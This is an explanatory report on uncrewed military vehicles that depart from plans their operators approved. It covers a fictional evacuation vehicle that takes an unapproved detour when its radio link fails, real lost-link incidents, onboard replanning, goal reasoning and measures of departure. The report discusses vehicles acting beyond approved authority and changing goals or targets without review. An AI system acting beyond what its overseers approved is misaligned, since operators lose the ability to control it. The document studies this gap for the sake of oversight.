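# When an Autonomous Vehicle Departs from the Plan Its Operator Approved

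## Plan previews, approval and onboard replanning

Uncrewed vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no driver or pilot aboard. A person can steer one by remote control, but military systems can also work from a plan. Software proposes where the vehicle will go, what it will do there and when, and an operator reviews the proposal on a screen and approves it before the vehicle sets off. If a tree then blocks the track, an enemy appears or the radio link drops, software on board can change the plan. The vehicle then follows a different plan from the one the operator approved.

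Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, tell a fictional story in which this happens to a ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier. They call it a theorised view of where such systems may be heading. The story illustrates their proposal that officers should command robots much as they command subordinates, by giving them a purpose and bounds and leaving the movements to the machine. It cannot show that a real vehicle would behave this well, but it lets readers compare the commander's exact words with what the vehicle then did.

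### The fictional evacuation

A weapon hits an armoured vehicle near a team of soldiers on foot, leaving one of them unconscious and in need of surgery. Aircraft cannot come because there are surface-to-air weapons in the area. The commander tells one of the unit's autonomous ground vehicles, in ordinary speech, what the priorities are and where to take the soldier. The unconscious soldier is the only person aboard.

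The vehicle's console offers three routes. The first crosses open ground and is the fastest, but has the highest risk that the enemy will spot the vehicle. The second runs off-road, partly under trees, at moderate risk, though debris and large objects often block it. The third hides the vehicle best but is steep, narrow and slow, and could drain its energy. The console also estimates completion time, chance of detection, energy use, chance of mechanical failure and mission complexity. The commander changes settings such as speed to see how the risk changes.

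A display of this kind is a plan preview, which shows an operator the routes, tasks, timings and expected results of a mission before they approve it. Simpler previews exist in working software. *Extending QGroundControl for Automated Mission Planning of UAVs* (2024) describes an addition to an open-source ground-control program for drones that lets the operator generate mission plans automatically, view them, simulate one and replan during the flight. Choosing among the plans takes enough work that the paper suggests a decision aid.

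The commander picks the second route, which protects the remaining soldiers better than the first and still gets the casualty to surgery in time. It is now the approved plan, meaning the plan in the preview when the operator said yes. In the accompanying order, the commander puts concealment above speed and requires the vehicle to report back immediately if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits. If it leaves the route in a way that adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, the commander's instruction is to "notify me with a recommendation".

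The vehicle replies with a backbrief, a subordinate's restatement of the task to the commander before carrying it out. The message confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints. The U.S. Army's official dictionary, *Operational Terms*, uses the word more narrowly, for a briefing on how subordinates intend to do the job. The vehicle's message is closer to what the dictionary calls a confirmation brief, a check straight after the order that subordinates have understood it.

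The vehicle then sets off. The trail is drier than usual and the vehicle throws up more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay within the moderate risk of detection, which adds 2 to 3% to the trip. It reports the change in a short message, and the commander acknowledges it and agrees. Further on, a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message with that figure, a warning about mechanical reliability and an update that the casualty is stable, but the message does not get through. The vehicle sends a second message saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead immediately, then takes the detour. The notification reaches the commander when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves the detour. The soldier arrives at the field hospital.

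The slowdown and the detour were both departures, meaning any difference, harmful or not, between the approved plan and what the vehicle does. The tree also forced replanning, which means making a new plan during the mission because the old one no longer works or no longer looks best. There are several types of replanning, and a vehicle can also swerve or slow without a new plan. The amounts are small. On a one-hour drive, the commander's 5% would be three minutes, the slowdown one or two, and the detour a little over four. Hepworth and colleagues do not state whether the 7% includes the time lost to the dust. If the 7% is additional, the soldier arrives 9 to 10% later than planned.

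The blocked track was not much of a surprise either, since the preview had warned of debris on that route. The order lacked a branch, the U.S. Army's term for options built into a plan for changing direction if an anticipated disruption occurs. With a branch, the commander could have approved a way around before the vehicle left, and the failed message would have mattered far less.

### Why operators approve plans instead of steering

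Steering takes the whole attention of at least one person. UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier* describes an evacuation in which the robot carrying the casualty got stuck in mud in an open field and a second robot had to pull it out. The operation lasted more than six hours and occupied an operator and a navigator under a squad leader. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) quotes Ukraine's defence minister as saying there were more than 9,000 ground-robot missions in March 2026 alone, and reports that the ministry contracted 25,000 of the machines for the first half of the year. An army short of soldiers will struggle to find a crew for each of them.

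Aircraft have the same problem. *GURU*, a 2026 paper on automating engineering and operations work, notes that U.S. civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave at least one operator per aircraft as the military norm in 2019. The civil limit is a legal one, but it reflects how much attention direct control demands. Around that time, DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) demonstrated an alternative in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and no GPS. Another DARPA programme, OFFSET, considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots, too many for a person to steer individually. Instead, the person states the purpose and constraints, handles exceptions and gives authorisation, while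 the robots work out their own movements.

Watching the vehicles also has limits. *FleetScape* (2026) presents a mixed-reality table on which an operator follows a fleet of drones in miniature. Six experienced pilots used it to supervise up to 15 drones in a simulated building inspection. The display helped them keep track, but their situational awareness reached a limit as the fleet grew. A study of six pilots inspecting buildings with no enemy present cannot establish how many drones an operator could follow on a battlefield, but a similar limit there is plausible. This matters because an operator who can no longer follow every vehicle will not notice a changed route just by looking.

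Approving a plan, unlike steering, also tells everyone else what to expect. *Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning for Human-UGV Casualty Evacuation* (2026) tests a scenario in which a team on foot and a ground vehicle take turns carrying a 100 kg casualty, handing over at three points. The soldiers can cross dense forest and steep ground that the vehicle cannot, and whoever reaches a handover point first waits for the other. If the vehicle replans and arrives late, the soldiers are left standing in the open with the casualty. The approved plan is partly a commitment to them, and the person who approved it may be the only one able to warn them that it has changed.

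A plan that a commander can approve in a minute or two and then mostly leave alone is useful even with a single vehicle. In the fictional evacuation, the commander is also fighting a battle, and a traditional evacuation would have pulled more soldiers out of it.

### Changing the plan while the operator is out of reach

A contested environment is an area where an enemy attacks vehicles or disrupts their communications and navigation. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* explains that jamming cuts voice and data networks, interference with satellite navigation degrades position and timing data, and spoofing feeds platforms false data. A plan can therefore fail because the ground differs from the map or because the vehicle can no longer reliably locate itself on the map.

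Russian forces also watch the paths that Ukrainian evacuation robots take, and either send drones against the robots or wreck roads and pontoon bridges to block the way, according to the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*. Murdoch (2026), in *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, also reports drone and artillery attacks on the robots. The tree in the fictional example fell by itself, but a blocked track on this front is quite likely to be deliberate, and the obvious detour may be the route the enemy wants the vehicle to take.

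Operators would most like to have a say at these moments, but the same enemy may have cut the radio. Lost link is the loss of the radio connection between operator and vehicle. It can affect the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, or the downlink, which carries its status back, according to the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023). Under the FAA's definition, the aircraft then performs "a predictable or planned maneuver". That is a contingency rule, an instruction given before the mission for a named event, so people on the ground can know in advance what the aircraft will do. The vehicle in the story instead went ahead with a route that nobody had seen, after its link failed for an unexplained reason (Hepworth and colleagues write of a dead zone and never mention jamming).

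A vehicle under orders to stay hidden may reveal itself if it has to contact its operator before changing course. Electronic warfare raises the risk that an enemy will detect and target whatever is transmitting. A Ukrainian medic told the Kyiv Independent that Russian troops listening to the radio send drones as soon as they hear the word "evacuation", though this is one medic's account and concerns voice radio. Hepworth and colleagues argue more generally that the more a system depends on constant observation and instant intervention by a human, the more an enemy gains by attacking the link, so the vehicle needs some authority to act on its own.

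Supervising many vehicles depends on communication even more than steering one does. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) traces the move in drone operations from one operator per drone, to one operator for many, to several operators sharing a large fleet, and ties the success of that last arrangement to robust networks. Armed forces cannot count on such networks. CODE flew its trials without communications years ago, yet at a special-operations conference in 2026 David Breede, a senior acquisition official at U.S. Special Operations Command, was still asking how to operate "completely untethered to RF" (without radio). According to Military Embedded Systems, he attributed part of the problem to habit after two decades of dependence on full connection with higher headquarters.

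### What "notify" left open

Whether the fictional vehicle had permission to take the detour depends on what "notify" means in the order. If it means to inform someone and carry on, the commander had already allowed detours of any length as long as a message followed. In that case, the vehicle did nothing wrong except lose a message, and the commander's approval added nothing. But the vehicle was to notify "with a recommendation", and the recipient can reject a recommendation. On that reading, the vehicle had to wait for an answer.

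This gap is familiar in system design. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) contrasts two search drones. One may track a person it has found without asking, while the other first needs explicit human confirmation. The paper treats the first as more autonomous. Engineers also distinguish management by consent, in which the system acts only after the operator agrees, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects. The commander's order doesn't fit neatly into either category. Hepworth and colleagues lean towards consent, since they treat the 5% as an allowable limit, describe the vehicle as seeking guidance, and call the detour "originally unapproved".

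Even on the stricter reading, the order does not cover what to do if no answer comes. The vehicle could have waited, though it is unclear for how long, or gone back to try another way. Its designers had already made that decision for the commander by giving the software more freedom when the link was down and having it evaluate its options against the commander's intent.

Commander's intent is a short statement of a mission's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan fails. Under U.S. Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander’s Intent*, its purpose is to let subordinates "depart from the original plan when the unforeseen occurs" in a way consistent with their commander's aims. This supports the vehicle's detour around the tree. A human sergeant with a casualty aboard and a dead radio would probably have done the same, and few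 officers would object.

The case against the detour is that the commander's intent contained conflicting aims. Hepworth and colleagues summarize it as saving the life, keeping cover and avoiding delay, and the detour gave better cover but added delay and a higher risk of breakdown. The commander had ranked concealment above speed, but only within the allowable time, and only the 5% figure defined what was allowable. The casualty was stable, so a short wait might have done little harm. The commander's trust in a sergeant also came from years of shared training, while trust in the vehicle could come only from testing and certification in the months before. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines and base their argument on the commander's confidence in the system.

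The commander had a chance to catch the problem before the vehicle left. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a teaching page, describes the confirmation brief as the point at which a commander finds gaps in the plan and differences between the plan and what subordinates intend to do. The vehicle's backbrief repeated the route and the constraints but didn't include what the vehicle would do if a message went unanswered. Including that would have exposed the disagreement.

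The soldier lived, and the commander approved the detour once it was under way, but neither fact settles who had the authority when the vehicle turned off the track. In choosing the second route, did the commander approve a line on a map, the estimates beside it, or any route that served the same purpose? What must the operator's display show when the approved plan has changed? When must the vehicle stop and request approval again, if the answer may never arrive?

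## How a vehicle comes to act differently from the preview

The fictional evacuation vehicle slowed because of dust and drove around a fallen tree. Different parts of a vehicle's software can cause changes like these, and a preview can show only some of these changes.

*Autonomous AUV Mission Planning and Replanning*, by Woodrow, Purry and colleagues, describes a typical three-layer design for control software, from a British defence programme on underwater vehicles. The top layer works slowly and decides what the vehicle should do and in what order. The middle layer turns that plan into a sequence of commands. The bottom layer works fast, steering the vehicle and responding to its sensors. When the paper was written, in the mid-2000s, a person usually did the top layer's planning and the vehicle followed the resulting script. The programme moved some of that planning on board.

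A plan preview normally shows the top layer's output. A departure can start in the bottom layer, through reactive control, or in a contingency rule stored before launch. It can also start in the top layer, when the vehicle replans during the mission. Some research systems also choose a new objective.

### Steering around obstacles

Reactive control responds immediately to a sensor reading, for example by swerving around an obstacle, without a new mission plan. On ground vehicles it usually works alongside a long-range planner, which draws a route on a stored map. A local planner then uses what the sensors detect nearby to find a drivable path along that route.

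The U.S. Army Research Laboratory tested the limits of local planning in April 2009 at Fort Indiantown Gap, Pennsylvania. *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Two-Level Planning Technology Assessment* (Bodt, Childers and colleagues, 2010) describes a local planner that used information about the ground within about 40 metres. It assumed the planned route would be passable with only small deviations around obstacles. If it found no way forward, the vehicle backed up 5 metres and searched again, then 10, then 15. If it still found none, it called for an operator.

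The experimenters laid out seven routes on which they expected this method to fail. The vehicle could reach the destination in every case, but barrels, cones and parked vehicles turned the planned route into a dead end. They did not let operators help, and compared the local planner with two newer ones that could also take the long-range route into account while driving. The local planner reached the destination on 33% of runs, and the newer planners did so on 48% and 64%. All three got out of the dead end more often (40%, 52% and 79% of runs), but sometimes did not go on to reach the destination.

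Six of the ten authors worked for two robotics companies, General Dynamics Robotic Systems and Robotic Research, so developers took part in this government test. Still, the results were unflattering, as even the best planner failed to arrive about a third of the time on ground that the experimenters had deliberately made difficult.

That planner, the dynamic replanner, added what the sensors found to the long-range map and kept recalculating the route. When the new route differed enough from the old one, the vehicle switched to it. If the new route started more than 45 degrees away from the vehicle's heading, a separate program worked out a manoeuvre such as a three-point turn. An operator watching the vehicle turn around could not have told from the movement alone that it was replanning.

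The planner that managed 48% blended the two levels in a single sum:

total cost = local cost + 0.2 × long-range cost

The vehicle took the path with the lowest total, which was the local cost plus the long-range cost multiplied by a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left path has a local cost of 3 and a long-range cost of 20, while the right path has a local cost of 5 and a long-range cost of 8. With a weight of 0.2, the totals are 7 and 6.6, so the vehicle goes right. With a weight of 0.1, the totals would be 5 and 5.8, and it would go left. The team chose 0.2 after a limited number of trial runs. An operator looking at a route on a map would not see this weight, though it affects how readily the vehicle leaves the route.

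Reactive control mainly changes the path and the timing, usually by small amounts. It doesn't reassign tasks or pick a new goal, though a vehicle stuck in a dead end may fail to complete its task or reach its goal. A preview can't show which way a vehicle will swerve around an unknown obstacle, but it could show how far from the route the local planner may take the vehicle, and what the vehicle will do if it finds no way through.

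Simulating the mission with the vehicle's own software may not fill the gap. The Army team did 63 runs in a detailed simulator before going into the field. According to Bodt and colleagues, the simulator predicted 48% of the performance in the field. It left out ruts, gravel and road shoulders, and on some rugged runs the real vehicle did better than the simulated one. The simulated runs also varied too little. An operator who previewed one run would have seen a single clean track, though the same software might have produced several different ones outdoors. These figures describe one simulator in 2009 and shouldn't be read as an estimate for current ones, but the usefulness of any simulated preview depends on how often the real vehicle does the same thing.

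### Rules stored before the mission

A vehicle following a contingency rule, such as the lost-link manoeuvre described earlier, carries out a stored response. In *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (2020), MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh distinguish automatic systems, which carry out preprogrammed commands, from autonomous ones, which recognize their circumstances and decide between options. By that definition, an aircraft following a lost-link rule is acting automatically, even though nobody is controlling it.

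A stored rule can replace the rest of the planned path and timetable. A rule that sends the aircraft home also drops its remaining tasks, and in a team, someone else then has to do them. People write these rules before take-off, so a preview could show them in full. Two American cases illustrate why a stored rule can still surprise everyone involved.

On 2 August 2010, the U.S. Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, part of the same air station. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost contact. A Navy spokesman, quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, said the software should then have brought the helicopter straight back to the airfield to land. Instead, it flew northwest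 and entered restricted airspace around Washington.

The operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. By then it had travelled 23 miles (37 km). SpaceWar's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* reports that they took 20 minutes to regain control, and that the command responsible for North American air defence was about to send up F-16 fighters. The Navy said the helicopter never came within 40 miles of the capital.

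The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the helicopter not to follow its preprogrammed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. If so, the command and the lost link might each have been harmless alone, and the fault would have been hard to find by testing them separately. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, and that the Navy was still finishing its investigation when it gave its account. The Navy's account is therefore better evidence of where the helicopter went than of why.

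A preview would have shown the rule correctly, as a line back to the airfield, but the helicopter would still have flown northwest.

In the Nogales accident, the aircraft did start to carry out its stored rule, but hardly anyone knew what the rule was. U.S. Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, along the Mexican border on the night of 25 April 2006. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the sequence in its *Brief of Accident* (2007). The pilot's console froze, so he transferred control to a second console that a colleague had been using to operate the camera. On that console, a lever that had adjusted the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel valve. It was in the position that cuts off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The checklist required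 the pilot to match the levers before the transfer, but he was in a hurry and didn't use it.

The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. He cut the radio link so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, climb to 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) and circle until somebody restored contact. Without engine power it could not climb, and it sank out of radio range and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

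The NTSB attributed the crash to the unused checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. No lost-link rule could have kept the aircraft in the air, but the investigators also examined the aircraft's rule, and their findings matter for any operator who approves one.

The aircraft's response depended on where it was when the link failed. If the engine was working, the aircraft would turn to a preset heading and climb at full power for 51 seconds, skipping the climb if it was already near or above a preset altitude. It would then fly at that altitude to a point 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) away in the same direction, and follow a stored series of points until the link came back or the fuel ran out.

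The pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet. The aircraft then patrolled at 15,000 feet, in a band between 14,000 and 16,000 feet where the authorities restricted other traffic. If the link had failed there while the engine was running, the aircraft would have skipped the climb, because it was already well above its preset altitude, and headed for a point at 9,000 feet, 5,000 feet below the band reserved for it. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to Customs and Border Protection explains that the areas beyond the take-off zone needed a higher setting, and that the pilot didn't understand what would happen if he left it unchanged. He had entered the altitude at the start of the mission, as the procedure required, but it became wrong once the aircraft moved beyond the take-off zone.

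The rest of the rule was also hard to keep track of. The control station's computer held three lost-link profiles, and the crew chose one according to the area. A pilot said he had moved the profile's first point onto the second during the flight, which wasn't unusual. A contractor had picked the points using a satellite-image website, where some pictures were one to three years old. Neither the contractor nor the border agency used any other method to check that the points weren't over populated areas.

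Air traffic controllers had a different understanding of the rule. To keep the aircraft predictable, the Federal Aviation Administration's authorization for the flights required it to turn north if it lost its link, fly to an agreed location, hold there for 30 minutes and then move towards its home airfield in stages. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA found that the profile on board did not match this, and that the border agency routinely changed the profile without telling controllers. The controllers weren't familiar with the authorized version either. They assumed the aircraft would fly home, as it had done before when it lost its link, and their supervisor expected to hear within about 45 minutes that it had landed. For nearly three hours, the controllers responsible for the airspace did not know where the aircraft was.

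There were therefore at least three versions of the rule, one in the authorization, one in the aircraft and one in the controllers' memories. A preview would have helped only if it showed the version in the aircraft. Because the first leg started wherever the link failed, the preview would have needed to show the response from several points along the patrol and update whenever a pilot changed a setting. The NTSB made a less ambitious recommendation, that the agency review how it designed the profiles and train pilots in the flight path to expect.

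A U.S. Air Force MQ-9A, the military version of the same aircraft, crashed after its crews failed to replace an old emergency route. According to a U.S. Department of Defense investigation summary, one crew flew the mission and handed the aircraft to another crew for landing. The landing crew lost the signal coming from the aircraft and tried unsuccessfully to send it their own emergency route. Following procedure, they also cut the signal going to the aircraft, which made it fly the last emergency route it had received, from the mission crew. That route led away from the airfield. The mission crew had deleted none of its waypoints before the handover, and the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly them all and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the landing crew lost its signal. The landing crew's own route was suitable but never reached the aircraft, so a display showing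 that route would have misled them about what the aircraft was going to do.

### Making a new plan on board

A contingency rule sets the vehicle's response before the mission, whereas a vehicle that replans computes its response after something has gone wrong. With replanning, the operator can therefore preview only the method, the limits and examples of the result.

In Woodrow and colleagues' system, the operator gives the underwater vehicle a list of goals instead of a detailed script. Each goal has a position, a value, a duration and constraints such as the earliest and latest time. The vehicle builds a plan from the list and then monitors its progress, including its energy use and navigation data. If these differ significantly from the plan, it replans. An unexpected event or a new instruction from the operator can also trigger replanning.

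The software first makes a rough plan by selecting the goals that the vehicle can still achieve and putting them in the best order, using simple estimates of the resources each task will need. Then it plans each task in detail, for a specific time. If the detailed plan shows that the tasks need more resources than estimated, the software changes their order or timing. If the resulting plan differs from the current one, the software sends the new plan to the middle layer, which turns it into commands.

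In one simulated test, the vehicle kept four of its five goals and rejected the other because that goal had a lower priority and needed more energy than was available. The vehicle would therefore pursue only four of the five goals an operator saw on the preview. Replanning can change which tasks the vehicle does, as well as its path, its timing and the order of the work. Plan repair, a form of replanning that keeps as much of the old plan as possible, can limit the change, but the vehicle may still have to drop a goal if it lacks the energy for it.

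The choice of route between tasks works in a similar way. The software gives every possible route a cost, which adds up energy use, time, physical risk and the risk of detection:

cost = (a × energy) + (b × time) + (c × physical risk) + (d × detection risk)

The operator sets the weights a, b, c and d in advance. Woodrow and colleagues call the result the vehicle's "personality". In their example, a vehicle with weights set to save energy crosses shallow water, and a more cautious one goes around it.

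A vehicle's route can change even when the weights stay fixed. Suppose a vehicle considers only energy and detection risk, with weights of 1 and 2, and picks the route with the lowest weighted total. Route A uses 10 units of energy and has a detection risk of 2, for a total of 14. Route B uses 8 units of energy and has a risk of 4, for a total of 16. The preview shows route A, and the operator approves it. During the mission the current turns against the vehicle, and route A now needs 13 units of energy. Its total rises to 17, so the vehicle takes route B and doubles its risk of detection. It has followed the operator's preferences exactly as entered, but an operator who approved a low-risk route may well object. Currents near the coast can run as fast as an underwater vehicle travels, so a change of this size is plausible.

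Every stage of the cycle contains a decision made before the mission. The designers chose how large a mismatch has to be before the vehicle replans. If that threshold is too low, the vehicle changes plans constantly, and if it is too high, the vehicle keeps a failing plan for too long. They also decided what the software checks in a new plan. It can test a route against an exclusion zone that the operator drew on the chart, but it can't account for something nobody entered, such as soldiers waiting at a handover point for a vehicle that will now be late.

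The preview becomes out of date during the mission. The operator's console in this system had its own copy of the planning software, which checked the goals before the operator uploaded them. Woodrow and colleagues expected the two copies to diverge once the vehicle fell behind or replanned. When the vehicle could communicate, it would send its location, progress and battery level, and the console would use these to estimate the current plan. The vehicle might send the plan itself, but only over a good connection. So the operator could be looking at the console's estimate while the vehicle followed a different plan.

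This is the developers' own account of a prototype in simulation, written before the sea trials they planned for spring 2006. It describes how a replanning cycle works and one kind of change it can make, but provides no evidence about how often or how well a vehicle would replan at sea.

### Trading tasks within a team

A team of vehicles can also reassign tasks among its members. One common method is an auction. When a vehicle drops out, each of the others calculates how much extra time or energy it would need to take over the task, and the vehicle with the lowest figure gets it.

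Suppose one drone is searching a northern field, another is searching a southern field, and a third is hovering between them to relay their radio signals. The southern drone develops a battery fault and goes home. The northern drone would need 12 extra minutes to search the southern field, while the relay drone would need only five, so the relay drone wins the auction and leaves its post. Both fields get searched, but the northern drone may lose contact with the operator because the auction's calculation did not account for the loss of the relay. A fault in one drone has changed the task and route of another that was working properly, and may have reduced what the operator can see.

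Poor communication makes the result harder to predict. If the two remaining drones can't exchange messages, each may act as if it is the only one left, and both will fly to the southern field. Or the relay drone may not detect that the other has failed, and neither will go. A preview could show the initial division of tasks and the effect of losing each vehicle in turn. For three drones, that means three extra plans, plus the cases where two are lost. A fleet of fifty would require far too many plans for a person to review.

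DARPA's CODE programme tested cooperation between aircraft under these conditions, including in 2019 trials at Yuma, Arizona. DARPA funded the programme, so the reported result is a sponsor's claim. It supports the idea that a team can carry on when its commander can't reach it, but a successful demonstration doesn't show that the aircraft divided the work as the commander had expected.

### Changing the goal

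In all of these cases, someone other than the vehicle has set the objective. The underwater vehicle that gave up its fifth goal still chose from a list the operator had written. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues quote a definition that also takes the goals as given, in which an autonomous system selects between possible actions "in order to achieve its goals". Research on goal reasoning, by contrast, covers systems that can replace their goals.

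A typical design adds steps to the replanning cycle. The system detects when events don't match its expectations and looks for an explanation. It checks whether the explanation calls for a different goal. If so, it decides whether to pursue the new goal now, later or alongside the old one. It then plans as usual.

In the fictional evacuation, the vehicle kept its destination when the tree blocked the track and found another way there. If the casualty had started to deteriorate, a vehicle capable of goal reasoning might have headed for a closer aid post with fewer facilities instead of the field hospital, or stopped and transmitted a call for help, giving up concealment. Any of these choices could be right. But the commander had approved a trip to a hospital, and changing the destination departs from that plan much more than a 7% detour does.

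How large the change looks depends on how broadly one describes the goal. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues cite another definition, in which an intelligent system pursues sub-goals that support an ultimate goal. If the ultimate goal is to save the soldier, reaching the hospital was a sub-goal, and going to the aid post is another way to achieve the ultimate goal. If the goal is to deliver the soldier to the hospital, the vehicle has abandoned it. An engineer who says the system never changes its goal and a commander who says it did could both be right about the same event.

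Even ordinary safety rules change a vehicle's goal in a limited way. When a vehicle runs low on power and turns for home, its goal switches from completing the task to surviving. A preview can show this because the designers fixed the alternative in advance. It could also show a short list of permitted goals and what would cause the vehicle to switch to each one. If the software can form goals that nobody listed, the preview can't show them, and the operator is approving how the software chooses its goals. A new goal that involves attacking something raises further problems, which belong in a discussion of the use of force.

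### Evidence from vehicles now in use

Reports from Ukraine provide plenty of evidence that ground robots work under fire, but much less about onboard replanning. In the Kharkiv evacuation described earlier, people dealt with the stuck robot. An army can run thousands of robot missions a month this way without any onboard planning.

The special-operations official's question about working without radio also suggests that CODE's trials did not convince the people who buy these systems that vehicles can replan properly on their own. It was only one remark, but he would have had less reason to make it if units could already rely on vehicles to do this.

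What it means to call a newer system autonomous depends on how its developers use the word. The U.S. Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. If one of them completes a flight with nobody at the controls, it may have followed a stored route the whole way, which MahmoudZadeh and colleagues would call automatic. It may also have avoided another aircraft on the way, which is reactive control. Similarly, a swarm of drones that hits its targets after losing its radio link may have been following a contingency rule or a fixed division of tasks. To establish that a vehicle replanned, an observer needs the plan loaded before take-off, the event that upset it, the new plan, and the time the vehicle adopted it. A company can supply all of these, but the evidence would be much stronger if an outside test organization chose the event without telling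 the company beforehand.

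## Measuring how far execution departs from the plan

An engineer can measure how much a vehicle's plan changed by comparing the original with the one that replaced it. The result depends on which features the engineer compares. For example, the fictional evacuation vehicle's detour around the fallen tree changed its path and arrival time, but not its destination or passenger.

To measure a departure during a mission, software has to combine what the vehicle has done so far with what it now plans to do, and compare the result with the approved plan. If it compares only the remaining steps, every completed step will look like a deletion.

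The comparison also has to use the plan the operator approved, not the latest version. Suppose a vehicle replans five times and replaces a different step each time. Each plan differs from the previous one by a single step, but the last differs from the approved plan by five. An alarm that compares each plan only with the previous one, and goes off only when two steps have changed, would miss this.

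### Five measures of a departure

The difference in actions is the number of steps that the vehicle adds, drops or replaces. A step is an item in the plan, such as flying to a waypoint or photographing a bridge.

The difference in path is the distance between the vehicle's track and the approved route. An engineer could use the maximum distance or the average. A drone that strays 500 metres once has a larger maximum than one that flies 50 metres to the side all the way, but it may have a smaller average. Neither figure reflects the terrain, and a 50-metre departure could put a vehicle on the exposed side of a ridge.

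The difference in timing is how early or late the vehicle reaches each point. Total duration isn't enough to measure this, because a vehicle that reaches a handover point 10 minutes late, keeping soldiers waiting, might speed up afterwards and finish on schedule.

The difference in expected result covers changes in what the mission should achieve and in estimates such as the risk of detection. In the earlier example, the underwater vehicle that switched from route A to route B could still do the same tasks, but its risk of detection doubled.

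One way to measure departure is by the constraints broken, meaning the mission rules that the vehicle violates. Schnakenbeck, Sieber and colleagues (2024), in *Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on preventing faults in uncrewed vehicles, separate these rules from the plan. They argue that a plan gives only a rough course and that a vehicle can deviate slightly without harming its purpose. They propose also sending the vehicle a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a restricted area. Onboard software checks the vehicle's expected next position against this list, using either its next waypoint or an estimate from its position, heading and speed, so that it can react before the vehicle crosses the boundary.

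A vehicle can also break a constraint without departing from the plan. If someone closes an area after the operator has approved a route through it, a vehicle that keeps exactly to the planned actions, path and timing will enter the closed area.

### Counting changed actions

Research on automated planning has mostly measured the difference in actions. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, studied what software should do when the world or the goals turn out to differ from what the plan assumed. A stable new plan, in their sense, stays close to the old one. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, restate the measure as a sum:

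distance = (actions in the old plan but not the new) + (actions in the new plan but not the old)

A distance of 0 means that the two plans contain the same actions.

Suppose a drone's approved plan has ten actions: take off, fly to six waypoints in turn, attack a radar at site A, fly to a recovery area and land. On the way, the drone detects an air-defence system and replaces all six waypoints, but does everything else as approved. Six actions are removed and six are added, so the distance is 12. If the drone keeps its waypoints but attacks a radar at site B instead of site A, one action is removed and one is added, so the distance is 2.

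The operator may not mind which way the drone flew, provided it kept clear of danger and of other aircraft. The change to site B matters far more, despite its smaller score, because nobody reviewed that site and it could be next to a school.

The score also depends on how finely the designers divided the plan. If they had written the six waypoints as one action, "fly the northern route", the change of route would score 2, the same as the change of target. With 60 waypoints instead of six, it would score 120.

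The table applies all five measures to these two changes and to a third, in which the drone flies its approved route more slowly. The distances and times are invented.

| Change | Actions | Path | Timing of attack | Expected result | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six new waypoints | 12 | Up to 3 km off route | 4 minutes late | Same radar destroyed | None |
| Site B instead of site A | 2 | Same until the attack | On time | Different radar destroyed | One, if the operator listed permitted targets |
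| Slower flight | 0 | Same | 20 minutes late | Same radar destroyed | One, if the attack had a deadline |

### Repairing the old plan or starting again

Fox and colleagues used their measure to compare planning again from scratch after a plan fails with plan repair, which adapts the existing plan. To do the repair, they modified a planning program called LPG. Repair produced more stable plans and could also produce them more efficiently. They also argued that stable plans are easier for human observers to follow, but they reported results only about plans and computation.

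Their tests also left out upsets partway through a plan, the case that matters most for a vehicle on a mission. They changed only the starting conditions or the goals, as if something had gone wrong between planning and departure. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, extended the LPG software to handle upsets partway through a plan. They also built their own repair program, SHOPFIXER, with U.S. Air Force funding. It works on plans that break large tasks into smaller ones, like the branches of a tree. When an event makes a step impossible, the program finds the smallest branch containing that step and replans from there.

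The tests used more than 700 problems from three standard sets, about filling orders, operating planetary rovers and pointing satellites. In each run, a random event made the plan unworkable, such as a rover losing a sample or a satellite losing power. With both programs, repairing the old plan kept more of it than planning from scratch did.

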